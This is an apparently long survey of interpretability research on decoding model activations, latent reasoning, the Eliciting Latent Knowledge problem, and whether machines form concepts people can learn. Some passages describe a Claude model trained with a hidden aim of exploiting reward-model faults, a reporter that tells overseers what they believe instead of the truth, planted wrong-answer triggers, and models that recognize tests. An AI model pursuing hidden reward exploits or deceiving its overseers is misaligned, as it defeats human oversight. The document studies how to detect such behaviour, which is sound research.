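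Bazzani and Mossing also showed that descriptions can reveal things a model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what the native language of an English essay's writer was. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own vectors than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the same test would reveal little about a model that capable.

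Descriptions can become less useful even as their reconstruction score improves. As training continued, the score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

### Descriptions and predictions

A good explanation of behaviour should help someone predict what a model would do in slightly different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this idea. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function that returns a random number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

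The researchers collected many such experiments, then gave an AI agent each transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the model's behaviour would change. The agent's predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. This held for both models studied and for agents from three companies.

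The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. A correct description of a vector's contents can therefore leave out why the model acts as it does. The result also makes success at finding planted secrets less impressive, because training a model to keep one secret may make that secret unusually easy to find.

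### Recovering a formula or a program

A formula states exactly how outputs depend on inputs, and anyone can use it to calculate a prediction. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues extracted formulas from networks by a method now known as symbolic distillation:

1. They trained a network to predict the motion of particles. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computed a vector, and another part used the sum of these vectors to predict how each particle would accelerate.
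2. They penalized large entries in the vectors, so that only a few entries carried information.
3. A search program tried out many formulas for those entries and favoured short, accurate ones.

The entries were weighted sums of the components of the forces between the particles, and the search recovered the known force laws. Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to simulations of dark matter and found a new formula for how densely it gathers. The formula was more accurate than the network on a kind of data that they had left out of training.

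In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on 30 years of real motions of the Sun, planets and large moons. Two years later, Eric Michaud and colleagues turned small recurrent networks into Python programs. They looked for whole numbers or on-off values encoded in the networks' vectors, then searched for rules that updated these values. The method worked for 32 of 62 simple tasks.

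The formulas are easy to check against new data, but a good fit doesn't prove that a network uses them. Any accurate model of the planets will produce data that fit Newton's law, whatever happens inside it. The matching vectors are better evidence because they connect the formula to a particular step of the computation. Cranmer and colleagues had designed their network to have such a step, and a short formula could describe the physics. Language models generally have neither advantage, although DISCOVER's equations and the helix for addition show that some of their computations have compact descriptions.

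### Can people read latent reasoning?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that feed vectors back into a model. They applied each method to GPT-2 Small and to a Llama model with one billion weights, and gave every model six reasoning vectors per question.

The researchers first checked whether the vectors affected the models' answers. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers when the researchers cut the latent reasoning short or removed it. Models that had learned to answer both with and without latent reasoning also scored within 0.4 percentage points either way. This confirms that Coconut's success on these puzzles came from its training. The models did need the vectors for school arithmetic, so the rest of the study used only arithmetic problems.

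To decode a vector, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked at the ten tokens that the model would have been most likely to write at that point. One question asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. The likely tokens included 30, 40 and finally 70, which are the results of the three steps in the standard solution. A program then searched all the questions for complete solutions in the right order:

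| | Share of questions with a complete solution |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% to 93% |
| Wrong answers | 24% to 36% |
| Solutions to unrelated questions, as a control | 2% to 8% |

The ranges cover the four models. The search could take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, it found complete solutions for 65% of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, but for only 8% to 17% of those from the other three models. Their vectors mostly contained the results of calculations rather than the numbers that went into them.

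A second method works without a known solution. Researchers guess which calculation produced a decoded number, then change the question to test the guess. If crosswords took 12 minutes, for example, the 30 should become 36. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested each step three times. For Coconut with GPT-2, they verified every step in 67% of correct answers when all three tests had to succeed, and in 93% when one success per step was enough.

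These results are strong evidence that people can sometimes read latent reasoning. But both methods trained models on written solutions, so the models' vectors may have kept the form of those solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning during pretraining might use steps that don't correspond to any written solution. The decoding also works worst on wrong answers, where an overseer would most want to know what happened.

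### A translator that reports what people believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) raises an objection to all methods that rely on human labels. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the security camera will show, and to do this well it represents what is happening in the vault. People train a second program, the reporter, to read the network's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward the reporter when its answer matches their own judgement.

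Two quite different reporters could earn a perfect score. One translates what the network represents. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that:

| Situation | What the network represents | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | present | present | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | "no" | "no" |
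| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | gone | present | "no" | "yes" |

The reporters give the same answers in the first two situations. If the third occurs in training, people will label it wrongly and the training will favour the human simulator, so the reporter would fail when people most need it.

Investigators who can detect photographs can correct the third row, but better labels won't help if a thief uses a trick that investigators cannot detect. Christiano and colleagues also considered rewarding simple or fast reporters, in the hope that translation would take less work than simulating a person. That might be true for a small network, but a large one could represent the vault in such unfamiliar terms that simulating the person would be easier. They found a possible failure for every strategy they considered, but this does not show that such failures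 are likely in practice.

The same objection applies to probes and oracles, since a probe trained on people's judgements of what is true could detect what people think is true rather than what is true. Natural language autoencoders are less open to this objection, because the main part of their training rewards reconstruction rather than agreement with people. But their training begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might represent while reading a text, and those guesses may influence everything that follows.

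Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify a vector without being true of it, so successful reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. If the verbalizer always used the same false sentence for a certain kind of vector, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the vector from that sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This suggests that truth helps, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.

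### How far the checks go

Planted facts are the most direct check, because researchers know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to exploit known faults in the models that score AI responses. It had learned about these faults from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. AI investigators using the autoencoder could discover the aim without seeing the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study.

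A translator that reported only what a reader of the transcript would believe would fail such a test, because the transcript doesn't reveal the secret. But a translator that reported what a well-informed investigator would believe could still pass. The test also covers only secrets that people understood well enough to plant.

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues studied a case closer to the vault problem, using models that gave systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on easy questions without Bob, then used them on harder questions with Bob. The probes usually detected the correct answer although the model gave the wrong one. This is encouraging because the probes did not simply follow the model's output, even on questions harder than those in their training. But people could answer the harder questions too, and the experiment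 did not test probes trained on labels that were wrong because people had been deceived.

Interventions test whether a description is related to the model's behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the other words to match. They then rebuilt a vector from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between them to the model's own vector. About half the time, the next line changed as they intended.

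In another test, the researchers asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not state odd numbers as the goal. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, where adding a vector related to "mouse" might simply have made that word more likely.

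Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection but dispute what the edited state is. It might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same edit could affect any of these. A similar doubt applies to descriptions which suggest that Claude recognizes a test. These descriptions become less common when researchers make the prompts more realistic, as expected, but a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

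To decide between such readings, researchers need situations where the readings predict different behaviour. In the vault, one internal state might represent the diamond's absence and another that people will think it is still there. Editing either could change what the guard system does. Researchers could tell the two states apart by independently varying whether the diamond is there and what the camera shows, but only if they already knew about the trick with the photograph.

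## Concepts for which people have no words

The methods for reading activation vectors assume that each vector has a correct English description and that the only problem is finding it. But several conflicting descriptions might fit a vector equally well, or none might fit. Philosophers debated both possibilities decades before language models existed.

### When several translations fit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also connected rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one of these means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need a translation of "is the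 same as". Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", and every answer will still fit. Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of translation runs as follows:

1. The only evidence for a translation is what speakers say and do in observable circumstances.
2. Several translation manuals can fit all of that evidence and still contradict one another.
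3. There is nothing more to meaning than such evidence could settle.
4. So there is no fact about which of these manuals is correct.

Quine later gave a general method for producing rival translations. A translator can take "Fido" to name the whole universe except Fido, and "is asleep" to mean "is the whole universe except something asleep". "Fido is asleep" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as on the usual reading.

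Many philosophers reject premise 3. Noam Chomsky objected that theories in every science go beyond the evidence, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about which theory is right. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even a complete physical description of the world would not determine which of his translation manuals is right.

Researchers who study networks have more evidence than Quine's linguist because they can read and change every number in a network, but some rival descriptions still fit the evidence equally well. For example, a dictionary of three colours and three shapes can describe the same vectors as a dictionary of nine coloured shapes, and both predict the same result when someone changes a blue square to a red one. This does little harm, because an overseer can use either dictionary. But the two reporters in the vault problem disagree when a thief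 puts a photograph in front of the camera, so there is a fact about which one translates correctly, even if nobody can discover it.

### Could a whole way of thinking be untranslatable?

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, addressed the opposite worry in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). His target was the claim that some people, or some other minds, might organize their experience with concepts that we could never translate. He argued roughly as follows:

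1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, so two schemes differ only if one language resists translation into the other.
2. Something must make an untranslatable system a conceptual scheme at all. The usual answers are that it organizes the world or that it fits the evidence.
3. Organizing requires separate things to organize, as tidying a wardrobe requires shirts and shoes. A language that sorts the things we know must have words for them, which we could translate.
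4. Fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true.
5. We cannot say what truth is for a language without translating it. To explain when "Schnee ist weiß" is true, we have to say in our own words that snow is white.
6. So we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

Davidson also considered languages that we can translate only in part. He argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true. We can then treat any remaining disagreement as a difference in either beliefs or concepts, and nothing forces us to choose concepts.

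Step 5 is the weakest. Thomas Nagel replied to it in 1986 by imagining people whose mental age never rises above nine. They could not understand or translate much of modern science, but it would still be true. We can then imagine beings who understand truths that we could not understand or translate.

Machines give us another reason to doubt step 5. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, beats every human player. The results of its games are enough to establish that it understands something about chess, even if nobody translates its activations. Davidson could answer that winning is evidence of skill, and that having concepts takes more than that. But an untranslatable skill would be as much of a problem as an untranslatable concept for an overseer who needs to predict what a machine will do.

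Even a sound version of Davidson's argument would offer limited reassurance, because it wouldn't establish how long a translation would be or who could follow it. Most English speakers can't follow a textbook on quantum field theory, even when it is written in English.

### A missing word, missing practice or missing capacity

There are three reasons why a person might not understand a machine's concept, and each calls for a different remedy:

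| | What the person lacks | Example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed concept | a short expression for it | Dutch *gezelligheid*, for English speakers | one or two sentences are enough to explain it |
| Hard-won concept | practice | what a chess master notices in a position | training improves the person's judgement of new cases |
| Concept out of reach | memory, speed or senses | a rule with a billion separate exceptions | every attempt to teach it fails |

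The Dutch example comes from *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which explains the word as warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company.

Arithmetic shows that some concepts are too complex for anyone to memorize. Suppose that objects have 30 properties, each of which is present or absent. That gives about a billion combinations, and a concept has to include or exclude each one. Writing down an arbitrary concept of this kind takes about 134 megabytes, as much as a text of about 22 million words. Few of these concepts have a much shorter description, because there are far more concepts than short descriptions. Fewer than one in 500 could be shortened by ten bits or more. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3 70B have room for about a thousand such concepts.

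This example is compatible with Davidson's argument, because every line of the list is in words people understand. A person with a computer could also look up any case. But the example is extreme, because a network could learn an arbitrary list only by seeing nearly all of it, and training usually favours regularities. A more realistic concept beyond people's reach might depend on several thousand weak clues at once.

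Failed lessons can't prove that people are unable to learn a concept, because a better lesson might succeed. The first version of an argument can be needlessly long. For example, Anthropic shortened the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than 200-fold within days.

No one knows how many of a model's concepts fall into each group. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research is about concepts that people readily understand, and that other concepts remain underexplored.

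### Why different minds might share concepts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could probably talk to aliens because they would think somewhat as we do. He reasoned that every intelligence has limited time and materials, so it needs economical methods, such as treating the world as made of separate objects. He also argued that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative with similar uses that every developing mind should come across them. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined several thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same form of counting.

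This is good evidence that counting is hard to miss, although the notation partly determines which programs are simplest. It is weaker evidence about complicated concepts, which have more possible alternatives. Even in arithmetic, the language models that add with circles use the same numbers as people but add them by a different procedure.

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends the argument to everyday objects. Its main proponent, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, starts from the fact that most details of a system have no effect at a distance. A balloon contains more than 10²¹ molecules, but to predict its behavior from across the room, you need little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. If the world determines which summaries are useful, very different minds should arrive at the same ones. Which details matter also depends on what a mind wants to predict and how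 precisely it can measure, so a machine with finer instruments might need concepts that we have no use for.

### Do networks agree about what is similar?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made convergence a testable claim by proposing that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same world. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for a network that has to perform many tasks, large networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

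Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted the matches. The overlap was larger for better language models but reached only about 16%. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated models would share about 1%. Huh and colleagues left open whether 16% is a lot.

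*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can appear to agree more than they do. Some measures of similarity rise automatically when the vectors are longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so deeper models are more likely to match well by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer belonged to their captions, and counted only agreement above what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence in measures of overall shape then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

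*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The measures that survived the correction use close neighbours and ignore distances, while those that failed cover all the items and use distances. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. It joins the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

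How strictly the lengths had to match depended on a setting τ, with each shared link counting for

exp(−|ln(length in one model ÷ length in the other)| ÷ τ)

If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, but for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. At the strictest setting, 0.0001, a link counts for almost nothing even if the lengths differ by only 1%. Distances can be broadly similar and still fail such a test, so the evidence for shared relations is stronger than the evidence against shared distances.

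### Translation without paired examples

If two models arrange the same things in similar ways, it might be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. Rishi Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 with embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. They trained a translator on vectors from two models, with no text that both had processed. Its output had to look like the second model's vectors, translating there and back had to restore the original vector, and texts that were similar before translation had to stay similar afterwards. The translations were very close to the second model's own vectors, with a cosine similarity as high as 0.92.

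This is the strongest evidence that separately trained models share structure. It is compatible with the weaker agreement on distances, because a translator can learn to stretch one space to fit another. It also shows that translation doesn't always require parallel texts. But the method only translates between vectors, and people don't have a collection of vectors for their own concepts, so it can't yet translate a machine's concepts into human ones.

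Language models also reuse representations across human languages. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, while separate features determined the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

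Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off models' written reasoning at different points in 11 languages to see how early they reached the right answer. The models often reached it before the written reasoning was complete, especially in languages with plenty of training data. Their internal predictions developed similarly in all 11 languages and broadly matched the English pattern. One explanation is that all languages describe the same world. Another is that the models learned mostly from English and use it to process other languages. In that case, their concepts would suit English speakers but would not necessarily be universal.

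A similar doubt applies to all these experiments. The models learned from text people wrote and pictures people chose to take, so they might agree with one another because they all absorbed human concepts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what a machine would come up with in a field where it no longer learns from people.

### Why machines might think in other concepts

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram observes that a human brain, with about 100 billion neurons, can handle compositional language, while a cat's much smaller brain apparently can't. A brain far larger than ours might cross another such threshold. At the very least, it could have a larger vocabulary, with words for patterns that we have to describe at length or don't notice.

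Wolfram connects this with computational irreducibility, his term for when a process can't be predicted faster than by running it step by step. Even such processes contain pockets of regularity, and he regards science as the search for them. He thinks there are infinitely many, so a larger mind could always find some that we have missed. This makes unfamiliar concepts likely, but people might well understand a regularity that they would never have found on their own. The comparison with cats is also less worrying than it looks, because people, unlike cats, can write things down and build computers.

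*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that takes the natural abstraction hypothesis seriously, argues that the answer depends on the type of concept:

- **Everyday objects.** A better way to recognize dogs probably uses much the same features that people use, so concepts like this should remain familiar as machines improve.
- **Scientific theories.** People have replaced their basic physics several times since ancient Greece, and a more capable machine would probably replace it again.
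- **Special purposes.** Nobody needs the concept of a pawn until someone invents chess. Machines that take on new activities will need new concepts for them.

The division is sensible. It explains why experiments on photographs and captions, which test the concepts most likely to be shared, find so much agreement.

Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that the gap will close as models grow. They argue that models will probably keep responding to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways that people can't follow, and that as machines overtake people in more areas, they will do more things that we don't know how to do. The second argument is stronger, because a strange response to a prompt may be a malfunction with no concept behind it.

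Evidence from chess is mixed on whether networks learn human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, although the program had never seen a human game. The matches therefore cannot come from human data, as they could in the experiments on captions, though people did invent the game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another strong chess network, with 270 million weights. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in deeper layers, whose representations they call alien. However, a probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong property, as the first probes for Othello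 did, or because the network has finished using the information.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then to teach them. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was slightly stronger, by enough to score about 61% against the other. The method then had four steps:

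1. **Extract a vector.** AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which v · z was higher along the continuation AlphaZero preferred than along those it rejected. Here z is the activation vector after each move.
2. **Find examples.** They searched for other positions in which the same v separated good continuations from bad ones.
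3. **Test whether it can be taught.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a vector only if they could rebuild it better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed another 27.1%.

About one candidate in 57 survived. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

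| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

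Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Whole-puzzle changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 would give a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice the error.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. When the researchers taught the weaker program, they compared teaching it with the concept's examples to teaching it with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely because grandmasters already look for such moves all the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

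If the gains are real, people can learn these concepts, but with difficulty. Four examples were enough to help a world champion, but a beginner would not understand them. We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn, because the researchers selected those that a weaker player could learn.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's own concept. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common. A grandmaster who finds the right move in two puzzles out of four may have acquired a different idea that happens to lead to the same moves as AlphaZero's in those two, just as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" both apply whenever a rabbit runs past. More puzzles could distinguish the two ideas in positions where they lead to different moves.

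### New words for people and models

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. Familiar names such as "sentiment neuron" suggest that the network's concept matches ours. It may not, and a new word helps us remember that. People can also use the new word in ordinary sentences, combining it with other words or negating it.

One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary as a single token and trains only that token's vector, using examples of answers that do and do not fit the concept. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent. In one experiment, researchers gave Google's Gemma a word for variety and asked it to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had about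 a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 attempts. With the word, its guesses varied much more.

Variety is a human concept, so here a person was teaching the machine. To learn a concept from the machine instead, the researchers trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe, on the grounds that some ingredients might be dangerous. Gemma gave answers of the first type an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and answers of the second type 3.2. The word therefore partly captures what Gemma rates highly, but the difference is small, and a person still has to work out the word's meaning from examples.

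A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma to explain its new words. To check an explanation, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version closed:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
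|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, so Gemma lacked, at most, names for these concepts. This is unsurprising, since people chose the concepts and could already describe them. Another Google model compiled each description from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, and it may have drawn on the style of those answers as well as their content.

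Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. That label may be too strong, because a person might also take "a lack answer" to mean one with something missing. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so their similar responses are limited evidence that the word has a shared meaning among machines in general.

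One experiment involved a concept that people can define but cannot recognize by reading a model's answers. The researchers trained a new word to mean answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. A word can therefore give people some control over a model's output even when they need a program to check the result.

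### A code made by people and a model

People and AI systems can also develop new words together. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players communicate about 27 pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. Each player first learned arbitrary labels, such as "watopo", for 15 of the pictures. In each turn, one player labelled a picture and the other had to pick it out from four. The study had 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B players, and 15 pairs of one person and one Llama player. Llama's weights did not change, but its prompt contained the current vocabulary and recorded whether each label had worked last time.

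Pairs of people improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Mixed pairs were right 66% of the time and ended below both other groups, but far above the 25% expected from guessing. More regular codes worked better in all three groups. People sometimes repeated a label to express number, so that "pufepufe" meant two green shapes.

Pairs of Llamas often reused one label for several pictures. Only 62% of their final labels were distinct, compared with 84% for people, and their labels were longer. Mixed pairs' labels were closer to people's in length and variety, which suggests that Llama adapted to its partner more than the person did. The researchers had told the 15 people in mixed pairs that they were playing with another person, and nine believed it.

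In the experiment, people and a model agreed on new words through use alone, but the unnamed concepts were of the easiest kind, since everyone already understood shape, colour and number. A harder test would use things that only the machine can sort at first, such as positions that illustrate one of AlphaZero's concepts. If a person and a machine developed a word for these positions, and the person could then apply it correctly to new ones, they would share the concept as well as the word.
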